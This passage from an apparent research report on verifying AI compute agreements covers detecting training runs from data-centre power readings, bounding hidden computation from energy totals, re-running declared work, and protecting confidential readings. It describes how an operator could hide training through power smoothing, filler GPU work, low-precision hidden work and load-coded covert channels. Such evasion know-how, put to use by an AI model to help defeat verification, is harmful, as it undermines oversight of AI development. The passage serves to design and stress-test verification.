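The last row shows a typical billing interval of 15 minutes. If the swing were at exactly 1 Hz, averaging over this interval would remove it completely, because the window contains exactly 900 cycles. At slightly different frequencies, up to 11 kW of the swing would remain, far too little to notice at a site that draws 120 MW.

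The simulations agree with the formula. At 20 readings a second, the tracker detected 94 percent of runs with a half-second window but only 32 percent with a one-second window. It probably still detected some with the longer window because not every run has a cadence of exactly 1 Hz. At 0.7 Hz, for example, a one-second window leaves 37 percent of the swing.

The meter must also take readings often enough. Kimpson and colleagues found that the tracker works well with at least two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second. With one reading a second, it caught only 33 percent of runs, and with one every two seconds it was no better than guessing.

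Two readings a second are just enough because the simulated meter does not filter out fast fluctuations. At that rate, readings can correctly show only rhythms up to 1 Hz. A faster rhythm appears at a false, lower frequency, so 1.3 Hz looks like 0.7 Hz. The tracker can still use it, because it relies on the rhythm being steady, not on its true frequency. Some real meters filter out fast fluctuations to prevent such false readings, which would remove the evidence of runs with rhythms above 1 Hz. A meter with this kind of filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range, so four or more would be a safer requirement.

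Existing equipment often falls short of this. Ardestani and colleagues explain that the power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and that Meta's monitoring system records a value only every few seconds. The tracker could not use these readings even if a verifier trusted them.

### Combining a day of readings

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce almost three false alarms a day at an honest site. The verifier therefore needs a way to combine many scores into one decision about the site.

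Kimpson and colleagues do this by comparing each score with 5,000 scores from simulated sites where the main job is inference. They call the share of those sites that scored at least as high p, and calculate

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The verifier multiplies the values of e together as they come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An ordinary score, which half of the comparison sites reach, gives an e of 0.71 and lowers the product. A score that only 1 percent of them reach gives an e of 5. A score higher than all 5,000 gives about 35, so two in a row are enough for an alarm after ten minutes.

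The verifier can check the product at any time without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm, which should stay below 0.1 percent however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days at sites without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms, close to the two that this limit allows. At a real site the risk could be higher, because the same harmless equipment might produce suspicious scores for weeks.

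Day-long monitoring matters most against an operator that is trying to hide training. The researchers simulated operators that knew exactly how the tracker worked and tried to avoid it. Most attempts failed, but the strongest concealment they tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. The combined test caught 44 percent of these runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Longer monitoring would probably not have caught most of the rest, because their scores were too similar to an honest site's.

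This concealment also made training less efficient. In an experiment with a small language model of 30 million parameters, the operator needed 93 percent more computing to get an equally good model. With that much extra computing, a run that normally takes 30 days would take 58 on the same hardware and use almost twice the energy. After the researchers adjusted the training settings to suit the concealment, the operator still needed 81 percent more computing. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for the largest models.

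### Other loads with a similar rhythm

Ansari pointed out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that no published study had measured how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training. Ansari added that power readings alone can't distinguish training from heavy scientific computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported a false-alarm rate, but only for simulated sites where the main alternative to training is irregular inference.

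They also tested whether other work with a regular rhythm would be mistaken for training. They ran three detection programs, which used more features of the signal than the tracker does, on five kinds of load that did not train a model. One was an ordinary program that repeated its calculations in a cycle like that of training, and another was inference with requests arriving in regular waves. The programs classified at least 97 percent of the recordings of every load as training. Better software can't fully solve this problem, because two jobs that draw power in exactly the same way produce the same readings.

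GPUs can also cause regular fluctuations in power draw themselves. On an A100, the researchers found fluctuations at about 0.31 to 0.45 Hz from the circuit that manages the card's power. These fluctuations should matter less at a large site, because the circuits on different cards work independently and so they partly cancel out.

A verifier could list the harmless rhythms in each site's power draw and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with known interference from their instruments. But it would need to inspect the equipment to make the list, and a training run could go unnoticed if its rhythm matched one on the list. It might be safer to ask the operator to explain each new rhythm and then check the explanation, for instance by having the operator pause the job said to cause the rhythm while the verifier watches the meter.

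An agreement might also permit fine-tuning or small training runs. The tracker could detect these too, but its score does not measure the size of a run. The verifier would need other evidence, such as energy use, to judge whether a run exceeded the limit.

### When the operator smooths its power

Data centre operators have good reasons to remove the rhythm even if they have nothing to hide. Large, regular swings can make distant parts of a power grid oscillate against each other or damage the shafts of generators. Choukse and colleagues describe how a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations in January 2019 that stopped only after the plant's operators took it out of service. The plant's output swung by about 200 MW, and the largest training jobs could cause larger swings.

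Utilities may therefore limit how much a data centre's power can fluctuate. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a limit that applies between 0.1 and 20 Hz, which covers the tracker's entire search range. The better an operator complies with such a limit, the less evidence a meter at the site's supply can collect.

Partial smoothing does not defeat the tracker. In the simulations, equipment that removed half the swing near the cadence reduced detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 to 100 percent of it around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz reduced detection to between 45 and 63 percent. The simulations did not include storage that levels the load completely.

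Such storage needs little capacity. Suppose a cluster draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds while it computes, then 70 MW for 0.3 seconds while it exchanges results. To keep the supply at the average of 91 MW, a battery would have to absorb 21 MW during each exchange and return 9 MW while the GPUs compute. It would store only 1.75 kWh per cycle, a small fraction of what an electric car's battery holds. But its electronics would have to handle 21 MW, and it would charge and discharge 86,400 times a day, which causes wear and wastes some energy.

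Kimpson and colleagues reply that the verifier can put a meter between the battery and the GPUs, where the load still rises and falls. A meter on the battery would work too. In this example, the battery would switch between absorbing 21 MW and supplying 9 MW once a second, so the meter would show the full 30 MW swing.

This is practical if the battery is in a separate building or serves a whole row of racks. It is harder if the storage is inside each rack, because the verifier would then need meters inside the racks, which would bring back much of the cost and intrusion that a site meter was supposed to avoid. Ordinary backup batteries are not designed to smooth swings that last for seconds, but *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10 kW prototype that is. When a rack's power suddenly fell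 by 80 percent, the prototype spread the change at the supply over tens of seconds. The paper puts the cost of its parts at $3,500, so the parts for 100 MW of racks would cost about $35 million, which is little compared with the price of the GPUs.

Operators can also smooth the load on the GPUs themselves, in which case moving the meter would not reveal the unsmoothed load. Meta runs a program that gives each GPU meaningless calculations whenever training leaves it underused. According to Ardestani and colleagues, this filler work can draw nearly 800 W per GPU, slows training by less than 3 percent, and completely removed the power pulses from training on a large cluster. Nvidia's GB200 has a built-in alternative that keeps a GPU's power above a chosen minimum. Even at the highest setting, the power can vary by at least 20 percent of the GPU's rating, so some of the pulsing might remain.

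An agreement could require operators to declare any smoothing and to switch off the filler work for ten minutes at random times. An operator hiding a training run would then have to expose the run's rhythm or pause the run, which the meter would record as a sudden drop in power. The utility would have to agree to these tests, because its grid would have to handle the full power swings during them.

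## How closely measured energy limits the amount of computing

A meter on a data centre's power supply may show that a cluster is training a model, but an agreement that caps computing also requires an estimate of how much computing was done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computing an operator could add before its energy use exceeded what an honest operator might need. For an Nvidia A100 GPU, they found that energy readings alone set only a very loose limit on this amount. Further checks could make the limit about twenty times tighter, but one of the most important checks is not yet possible.

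### Why one energy total fits many amounts of computing

The relation between power and computing, P = r × F + P₀, also holds for energy over a day or month: total energy equals the energy per operation times the number of operations, plus the overhead. For the same total energy and overhead, a cluster could therefore have run twice as many operations at 1 picojoule (pJ) each as at 2 pJ.

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so the energy per operation depends on how much circuitry switches and on the square of the voltage. Clock speed, the number of cycles per second, has no direct effect, because a faster chip draws more power for a shorter time. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so an operator can change the energy per operation by changing the clock speed.

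Kimpson and colleagues multiplied large tables of numbers on an A100, changing one condition at a time. The number format had the largest effect on the energy per operation. A chip can store a number in 32 bits (fp32), in 16 bits (fp16) or as an 8-bit integer (int8), and shorter numbers need less circuitry. The energy per operation was about 13.5 times higher in fp32 than in int8.

The values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of almost 1.9. Multiplying zeros used the least energy, because the circuits hardly switch. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect on another A100. The GPU drew 239 W when every entry in a table was the same and 398 W when the entries were random, although it ran about 4 percent slower with random entries. An estimate based on power would have wrongly shown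 the second job doing two-thirds more computing. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), other researchers found changes of nearly 40 percent on an A100 and repeated some of their tests on other GPUs, including the H100.

Where the chip kept its data made a difference of only 4 percent, but this calculation did a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetched. The difference would probably be larger for a job that spent more of its time fetching data.

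Kimpson and colleagues could not test the effect of voltage because the computing centre did not let them set the clock speed. They assumed a factor of about 1.5, and there is independent evidence that this is realistic. Schoonhoven, Veenboer and colleagues (2022), in *Going green*, found that an A100's voltage stays constant up to about 72 percent of its top clock speed and then rises. In their tests, settings that slowed the A100 by 27.5 percent increased its work per joule by 50.9 percent. They adjusted the program as well as the clock speed, so the lower voltage may not explain the whole gain.

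The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 pJ across the number formats and values that Kimpson and colleagues tested. A verifier who didn't know the format could therefore be wrong about the amount of computing by a factor of about 25.

### Spare energy and spare time

Suppose the operator declares a job and the verifier knows how many operations it required. The verifier works out the most energy an honest operator could have used for that job, and raises an alarm if the meter shows more. A low reading is not suspicious, because hidden work can only add energy. Kimpson and colleagues use the Greek letter β (beta) for the most hidden computing that would not raise an alarm:

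β = largest hidden computing ÷ the machine's peak capacity in the declared number format

Both amounts cover the same period. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared job really ran. Random meter errors average out if the verifier measures for long enough, but the uncertainty about energy per operation does not. Since β is a share of capacity, an operator could hide twice as much computing in two months as in one.

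The operator needs energy for the hidden work. It can free some by doing the declared work more cheaply than the verifier has to allow for, and by keeping the overhead low. This gives the first limit:

Hidden operations ≤ (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Dividing both sides by the machine's capacity gives a simpler form:

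Energy limit = s × h + b

- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared job uses.
- s is the range of energy per declared operation, divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation.
- b is the range of overhead power, divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation times the machine's peak operations per second.

The operator also needs time on the machine. A declared job that uses a share h of the capacity leaves at most 1 − h of the time free. The hidden work may use a format that runs faster, so the second limit is

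Time limit = γ × (1 − h)

where γ (gamma) is the peak speed in the hidden format divided by the peak speed in the declared one.

Hidden work has to stay within both limits, so β is the lower of the two. A larger declared job gives more cover, which raises the energy limit, but leaves less time, which lowers the time limit. The worst case for the verifier is therefore where the two are equal. Setting s × h + b = γ × (1 − h) gives h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ), and putting this h into either limit gives

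β = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

With a smaller declared job, the operator would run out of spare energy first. With a larger one, it would run out of time.

### The worst case on an A100

In the main example, the operator declares fp16 work and hides int8 work. The declared work used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, depending mostly on the data. To estimate the energy used by the hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues added int8 multiplications to a fixed fp16 job and measured the extra energy. They measured 0.53 pJ per operation and used the lower end of the margin of error, 0.51 pJ. This figure is lower than the 0.79 pJ above because it leaves out the power the GPU would have drawn anyway.

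The GPU drew 62.9 W before any program started and up to 96.2 W just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5 percent error in the GPU's energy counter widens the overhead to between 59.8 and 101.0 W, a range of 41.2 W. The A100's published peak speeds are 312 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8. The calculation is then:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26
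- γ = 624 ÷ 312 = 2
- β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The table shows how the limits change with the size of the declared job:

| Capacity the declared job uses | Energy limit | Time limit | Hidden computing the meter cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

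At 42 percent, an honest operator with a high overhead and data that takes a lot of energy to process could draw an average of 388 W, with 287 W going to the declared job and 101 W to overhead. A cheating operator could do the same job with 144 W, keep the overhead at 60 W, and use the other 184 W for hidden work without changing the meter reading.

A β of 1.16 means the meter can't rule out hidden computing equal to 116 percent of what the GPU could do by running fp16 work for the whole period. The figure can exceed 100 percent because int8 operations run twice as fast as fp16 operations, and the declared job leaves the GPU free for 58 percent of the period.

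This worst case is pessimistic in some ways, because it assumes that one GPU can combine the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead and the hidden work that uses the least energy, and that it reaches its published peak speeds. At the speeds the researchers reached, β would be 0.91. In a test on a real A100, they showed that an operator can hide at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity, though only with arithmetic that uses very little energy.

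### Whether hidden training would use short numbers

If the hidden work also had to run in fp16, β would fall from 1.16 to 0.66, because each hidden operation would use more energy and would run no faster than a declared one. Kimpson and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for an operator secretly training a frontier model, because they don't think int8 training could produce one.

Recent experiments weaken that assumption. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model in int8, although it predicted text less well than a 16-bit version. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with 4-bit numbers, whose final error was only 0.84 percent higher than with 16-bit training. Both models are tiny by current standards, so it remains unclear whether an operator could train a frontier model this way.

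Newer GPUs also run short numbers much faster. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 1,930 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 7,700 trillion in a 4-bit format, so γ would be 4. For Nvidia's Rubin generation, the published speeds in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) imply a γ of almost 9. With the A100's values for s and b, a γ of 4 would raise β to about 1.6. β could be higher still if 4-bit operations use less energy, as suggested by small tests in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), where one Blackwell chip drew about 17 W in a 4-bit format and 46 W in an 8-bit one. Nobody has yet measured β on these GPUs.

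### What further checks achieve

The figure of 1.16 already assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared number format. Kimpson and colleagues then added further checks and assumptions one at a time. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it:

| Added check or assumption | β | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted meter and confirmed number format | 1.16 | Energy ranges measured, but not the effect of voltage |
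| Verifier knows the clock speed and where the chip keeps its data | No figure | Not yet possible |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work | 0.34 | Difference between the two sides' hardware assumed |
| Hidden work resembles a real language model | 0.071 | Energy measured for two examples, resemblance assumed |
| GPU stays in use throughout | 0.059 | Overhead measured, constant use assumed |

By re-running the declared work on a metered GPU, the verifier can measure how much energy it needs with the actual data. This prevents the operator from passing off work that needs little energy as work that needs a lot. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's GPU may use slightly more or less energy than the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2 to 3 percent of those on the first. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a slightly larger difference, 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives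 the β of 0.34. If the verifier used another manufacturer's hardware and the difference were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54.

This check works only if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. A slower clock gives the same answers but uses less energy, so a re-run can confirm every result without revealing how much energy the operator used. If the clock speed is unknown, β stays at about 1, which is hardly better than without the re-run. Three methods could establish the clock speed, but none is ready for use: the chip could report it in a way that the operator can't forge, the data centre could lock it, or an antenna near the rack could detect it from the chip's radio emissions.

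The next step is to assume that the hidden work is useful. The hidden work that uses the least energy, at 0.51 pJ per operation, is multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. The researchers therefore measured part of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, running in int8 on ordinary text. It needed at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much, and β fell to 0.071. By the same formula, assuming that the hidden work is useful would reduce β from 1.16 to about 0.40 even without a re-run. This is still an assumption, since a different model or a more efficient program might need less energy.

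The last step narrows the overhead range by leaving out idle power readings from GPUs that have not yet started a program, because a GPU that is busy throughout the period can't have idle power that low. This reduces the range from 41.2 to 31.3 W and β to 0.059. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead, so a trusted reading of it would help more than a more exact re-run. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that such a reading could lower β to 0.030.

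### How to re-run declared work

A re-run also tests whether the declared job took place. Without re-runs, an operator could declare a job, skip it, and use the job's whole energy allowance for something else. Repeating all the work would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier repeats a random sample. Baker and colleagues set two conditions for this to work. Running the declared program must produce the declared results, and the operator must have no practical way to produce a convincing declaration without doing the work, for example by joining pieces of different training runs and presenting them as one.

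The operator also has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable into the data centre to hash all the traffic. The verifier would keep the hashes and could later ask for the data behind any of them to check that it still matches.

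Rounding makes the comparison harder. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s together first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers at once, and different models of GPU add them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that an honest operator's results may therefore not match an auditor's exactly. The verifier could accept small differences, as *DiFR* (2025) does for inference, but a dishonest operator might be able to hide something within that margin.

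For inference, the verifier can often reproduce the operator's results exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four models of Nvidia GPU round numbers. With a small language model, it reproduced the GPUs' results bit for bit. The operator has to record the type of GPU, the exact AI model, the software versions, how it divided the work among GPUs, and how many requests it processed together at each step. The method fails with software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, but Cankaya found this only in some programs for integer formats.

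The sample can be small. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false one. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 typical requests takes about one hundred-thousandth of the computing that a large AI service performs in a day. Sampling works well for an energy check because an operator that falsified few enough records to avoid getting caught could not hide much computing with them.

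Training is harder to re-run. Two honest runs with different random starting points produce different models, so the verifier can't simply train again and compare. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes checking short stretches of training instead. The verifier starts from a saved state and repeats a few steps with the same data in the same order.

Donaghy and colleagues made every step of their int8 training run exactly repeatable, even on a different kind of chip. They published a hash for each of the almost 81,000 steps, and anyone can repeat a step on a single GPU. But training took about five times as long as with ordinary software, and few companies would accept that slowdown for a frontier model. If the verifier had the same GPUs as the operator, results would not need to match across different chips, so the slowdown could be much smaller.

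The verifier would also need access to the operator's model and data to repeat the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a data centre that both sides trust and that reports only whether the declaration is correct. The operator would have to believe that nothing else could leak from it, and the paper warns that the information could be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

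### What the A100 figures leave out

All the measurements come from one model of GPU. The clock stayed within about 3 percent during the main measurements, near the top of its range, so 1.16 is not an upper limit for an operator that can choose its own clock speed. If a lower voltage cut the lowest energy per operation by a third for both declared and hidden work, the formula would give about 1.5. That figure may be too high, because a slower clock would leave less time for hidden work.

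The energy readings came from the GPU's own counter, but a verifier would use an external meter. That meter would also record cooling power and power-supply losses, which vary and would widen the range of overhead. If this variation added 40 W of uncertainty per GPU, the lowest β would rise from 0.059 to about 0.11.

Kimpson and colleagues used only the energy total to bound the amount of computing. They found with simulated sites that moment-to-moment readings can help identify the kind of work. These readings might also narrow that bound somewhat, since a real GPU can't change its power arbitrarily, but nobody has yet worked out by how much.

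There is also no version of the calculation for a whole site. The operator of a large cluster can decide which GPUs do the declared work and in which formats, and a shared meter does not record those choices. The figures for one GPU can still give a sense of scale. In 30 days, 100,000 A100s could perform about 8.1 × 10²⁵ fp16 operations. If β were the same for the whole cluster, the operator could hide the following amounts:

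| β | Hidden operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | 32 days |
| 0.34 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 months |
| 0.059 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 21 months |

With a β of 1.16, the operator could secretly train a model using 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order, in about a month. With a β of 0.059, this would take almost two years, and by then the model might be well behind its competitors. A treaty that had a lower threshold or lasted for many years would need a tighter limit.

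## Keeping the readings confidential

A tighter limit on hidden computing requires the operator to tell the verifier more about its work, such as which jobs it runs and on what data. Meter readings also reveal information, and frequent readings reveal more than rare ones. Legal protections such as the EU's confidentiality clause restrict who may see a report, but they can't undo a leak. Before an operator lets anyone install a meter, it will want to know what a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could learn from the readings.

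### What each level of detail reveals

| Readings | Number per day | What an outsider might learn |
|---|---|---|
| One total a month | Less than one | Capacity and growth |
| Every 15 minutes | 96 | Training schedule and customer demand |
| Twice a second | 172,800 | Rhythm and faults of a training run |
| 200,000 a second from one GPU | 17 billion | Kind of work, possibly the model's design and users' data |

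A monthly total mainly shows how much equipment the operator has running. If a site uses 36,000 MWh in June and 54,000 MWh in September, its average power has risen from 50 to 75 MW. In Meta's rack design, each GPU accounts for about 2.1 kW at full load, cooling included, so a competitor could guess that the operator had added about 12,000 GPUs. Satellite images of new cooling units would already have suggested a similar expansion, though less precisely.

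Readings taken every 15 minutes would also reveal the cluster's schedule. If a 100 MW cluster runs at a steady load for 60 days and then drops, a competitor could guess that a training run has ended and that a new model is coming soon. The run would have used 144,000 MWh, enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations at two picojoules each. Short drops during the run would suggest crashes and restarts. At a site that serves customers, the daily rise and fall in load would show how demand is growing and roughly which time zones it comes from.

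Readings taken several times a second show the rhythm of training. Kimpson and colleagues note that it varies with the size of the model, the amount of data in each step, the hardware, and the way the operator divides the work among chips. Many combinations of these factors produce the same rhythm, so a competitor couldn't work out the model's size from it. They could still count the steps (about 5.2 million in 60 days at one a second), notice when the operator changed something mid-run, and see how often faults slowed the cluster.

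The most detailed traces could expose the most valuable secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp only wanted to identify the kind of work, but they note that other researchers have recovered neural networks' architecture and parameters, and text entered by users, from physical traces of computing. *Energon* (2025) describes recovering design details of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from the power and temperature readings of Nvidia GPUs. The researchers used these details to build a substitute language model that scored over 93 on BERTScore, a measure of how closely texts agree in meaning. They also built substitutes for image models, and attacks prepared on these worked on the originals 93 percent of the time.

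These results come from several kinds of trace and model, so they don't show that a coil on one cable would reveal the parameters of a frontier model. A meter that measures the combined power use of thousands of GPUs should reveal much less about any one of them. An operator still has reason to be cautious, because someone could keep a recording and analyse it years later with better methods.

*Energon* recommends that only administrators be able to read the detailed sensors, and that other users see little more than how busy the GPU and its memory are. A verifier would then need an administrator account just to read the power, so it would be better to remove detail before the readings reach the verifier. Nearly all the useful signal from a GPU's cable lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so a filter that blocked everything faster would hardly weaken the check. But the filter might not protect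 the model's design, because *Energon* got its results from the sensors built into GPUs, which are much slower than that.

If the load at a cluster that does military work usually jumped the day before an operation, 15-minute readings would give an adversary warning. A monthly total would hide the jump, though it would still show roughly how much computing the armed forces use. An agreement could exempt military clusters, as the EU's reporting rules do, but prohibited training could then go undetected there.

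### How the verifier's device could leak secrets

An operator also has to consider that the verifier's meter could do more than measure energy use. A hidden transmitter could send out data from nearby equipment, and a network connection could give an attacker a way in. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the sensors off the internet for both reasons. A disconnected sensor can't easily send data to the verifier, and the verifier can't sabotage a site by sending one command to thousands of sensors at once.

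Taking devices apart can reveal hidden parts, but not reliably. If one device in a hundred contained a hidden part, opening 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, but the inspectors might not recognise the part. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites researchers who built a flaw into a chip by changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change, because the chip had no added parts and its layout was the same.

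Even accurate readings can leak secrets. A malicious program inside the cluster could raise and lower the load in a code, and anyone who received the readings could decode it. A one-way link would not prevent this. If each reading carried one bit, two readings a second could carry about 22 kilobytes a day. At that rate it would take almost 9,000 years to send a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, but only about two minutes to send a 256-bit encryption key. Readings every 15 minutes could carry 12 bytes a day.

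### Baker and colleagues' sensor layer

Baker and colleagues propose putting power meters or other sensors outside the AI chips and using separate computers to compare the readings with the operator's declarations. They leave many details open, but the check could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on one design for the sensor. In a treaty, each would also have to accept that design in its own data centres.
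2. The operator watches the sensors being made, and both sides inspect random samples, as with the probes on single GPUs.
3. The operator declares its computing jobs.
4. Inspectors read the sensors' logs at the site while the operator's staff supervise them.
5. Secure computers rerun random parts of the declared jobs and test whether the jobs account for everything the sensors recorded.
6. The computers release the result, which can be as little as a yes or no.

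The computers in step 5 can be at the site or somewhere else. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that the verifier supplies, secures and runs, in a building where the operator controls what leaves. The operator's guards would check that nobody carried out a storage device, watch the screens, and block radio signals, perhaps by enclosing the room in metal. This arrangement would let the verifier trust the result and assure the operator that nothing else got out.

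The least revealing way to do the accounting is to count the hours that the GPUs were busy. Suppose 10,000 GPUs run for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours, and each can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The operator declares jobs that needed 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations. The verifier assumes that the GPUs ran at half their peak speed, which Baker and colleagues say training runs commonly reach:

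1.08 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 6 million GPU-hours

That leaves 1.2 million GPU-hours unexplained. The operator may have hidden some work, or its software may have run less efficiently, at only 42 percent of peak speed. The verifier could get a better answer by estimating the number of operations from the power readings, or by comparing the detailed pattern of each job with the pattern it should produce, but both methods would require more revealing measurements.

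For an ambiguous result like this one, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly intrusive steps. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in some arms control agreements. If doubts remained, it could examine more of the operator's jobs and chips for a while. Next, the secure computers could release more than a yes or no, and more people could look at the declarations, beginning with the operator's own employees. Finally, the verifier's staff might read the code themselves, which would give up confidentiality altogether. In an emergency, the verifier could also demand that the operator shut down some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

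The other parties could also impose a partial penalty in a doubtful case. Otherwise an operator might build up a serious violation from many small ones, each with a plausible excuse.

### MIRI's system for parties that distrust each other

Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree that a complex chip is safe, however carefully they inspected it, so in this system each side relies on its own computers. They jointly inspect only parts that contain no digital logic, such as the enclosures, one-way optical links, and splitters that copy a light signal. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

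The system monitors data traffic instead of power, using devices like those that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues proposed for hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre:

1. The verifier's device copies the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside, and hashes it. The device has fixed circuits and runs no software, so there is little in it to attack.
2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre. A splitter gives the operator the same signal, and the operator recalculates the hashes to check that the device sent nothing else.
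3. Before the signal leaves the site, the operator's equipment converts it from light to electricity and back. This removes any message hidden in the light itself, and the equipment can also change the timing. The verifier's device gets a copy of the new signal to check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.
4. The operator stores the original data and a list of what it contains.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a group of isolated computers inside the data centre.
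6. These include at least three separate systems from different suppliers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each repeats the computing and checks it against the rules.
7. The systems compare their results. If they agree, a short message goes to both sides.

If no data looks suspicious, the message might contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. Otherwise, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The data itself never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

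An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the systems can't reproduce a result, someone has to find out whether the operator made a false declaration or the equipment malfunctioned. If the systems disagree with each other, nothing leaves the building and the disagreement leads to an investigation. A dishonest verifier could cause such faults on purpose, since each could carry one bit of secret information out. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

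Cankaya says an investigation must end by attributing the problem to an error or to bad faith, but doesn't say how it would proceed. Baker and colleagues' steps could provide part of the procedure. Nobody has yet built all the parts of the system, though Cankaya hopes to use mostly ordinary components and keep its cost below 10 percent of the AI hardware's, ideally below 1 percent.

A power meter could use much the same arrangement. Each side would have a computer in a guarded room at the site, and a splitter would give both computers the same readings. Both would run the program that looks for the rhythm of training. If the computers agreed, they could send out a hash of the day's readings and a yes or no. Cankaya already proposes something similar for the sensors that listen for suspicious radio and sound signals from the servers. Those sensors would send the verifier only an alarm.

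### How nuclear inspectors protect secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has its own power monitors at some research reactors. A reactor that produces more energy than its operator declares could be making extra plutonium. The monitor measures how much water flows through the cooling circuit and how much the reactor heats it:

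Thermal power = water flow × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

If 400 kg of water passes through a reactor's cooling system every second and warms by 15 °C, the reactor's power is 400 × 4.18 × 15, or about 25,000 kW (25 MW). A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so 300 days at that power could produce around 7.5 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as about enough for a nuclear weapon. For a known reactor and fuel, the plutonium made per megawatt-day is far more predictable than the energy used per operation on a GPU, so the IAEA can draw firmer conclusions from energy than an AI verifier could. The readings also reveal little, because the operator has already declared the reactor's power.

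The IAEA sometimes shares equipment with a plant's operator or with another inspectorate, such as Euratom in Europe. It still has to reach its own conclusions, so it needs a way to authenticate the data, such as a digital signature that the instrument adds before anyone can change the reading. Seals show whether someone has opened a cabinet between inspections, and some electronic seals record the time of every opening. Baker and colleagues borrowed supervised log reading and the operator's random device checks from IAEA practice.

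Warheads are harder to inspect because the radiation measurements are themselves secret, since they can reveal a warhead's design. To protect the design, researchers have developed information barriers, which take the measurement inside a closed system and show the inspector only the agreed answer. Cankaya describes two, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET uses simple hardware to run software that both sides developed together, and the inspector sees only whether the object passed. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single task, analysing a compressed version of the radiation spectrum. Cankaya writes that after three decades of work, researchers have still not built mutually trusted electronics beyond the very simplest chips.

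A cluster's monthly energy use is less sensitive than a high-frequency power trace from one of its GPUs, much as a reactor's power is less sensitive than a warhead's radiation. An agreement that required only energy totals could probably rely on seals, signatures and a locked cabinet. If it also required identifying the work on each chip, it would need something closer to an information barrier.

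### Why the two sides need different assurances

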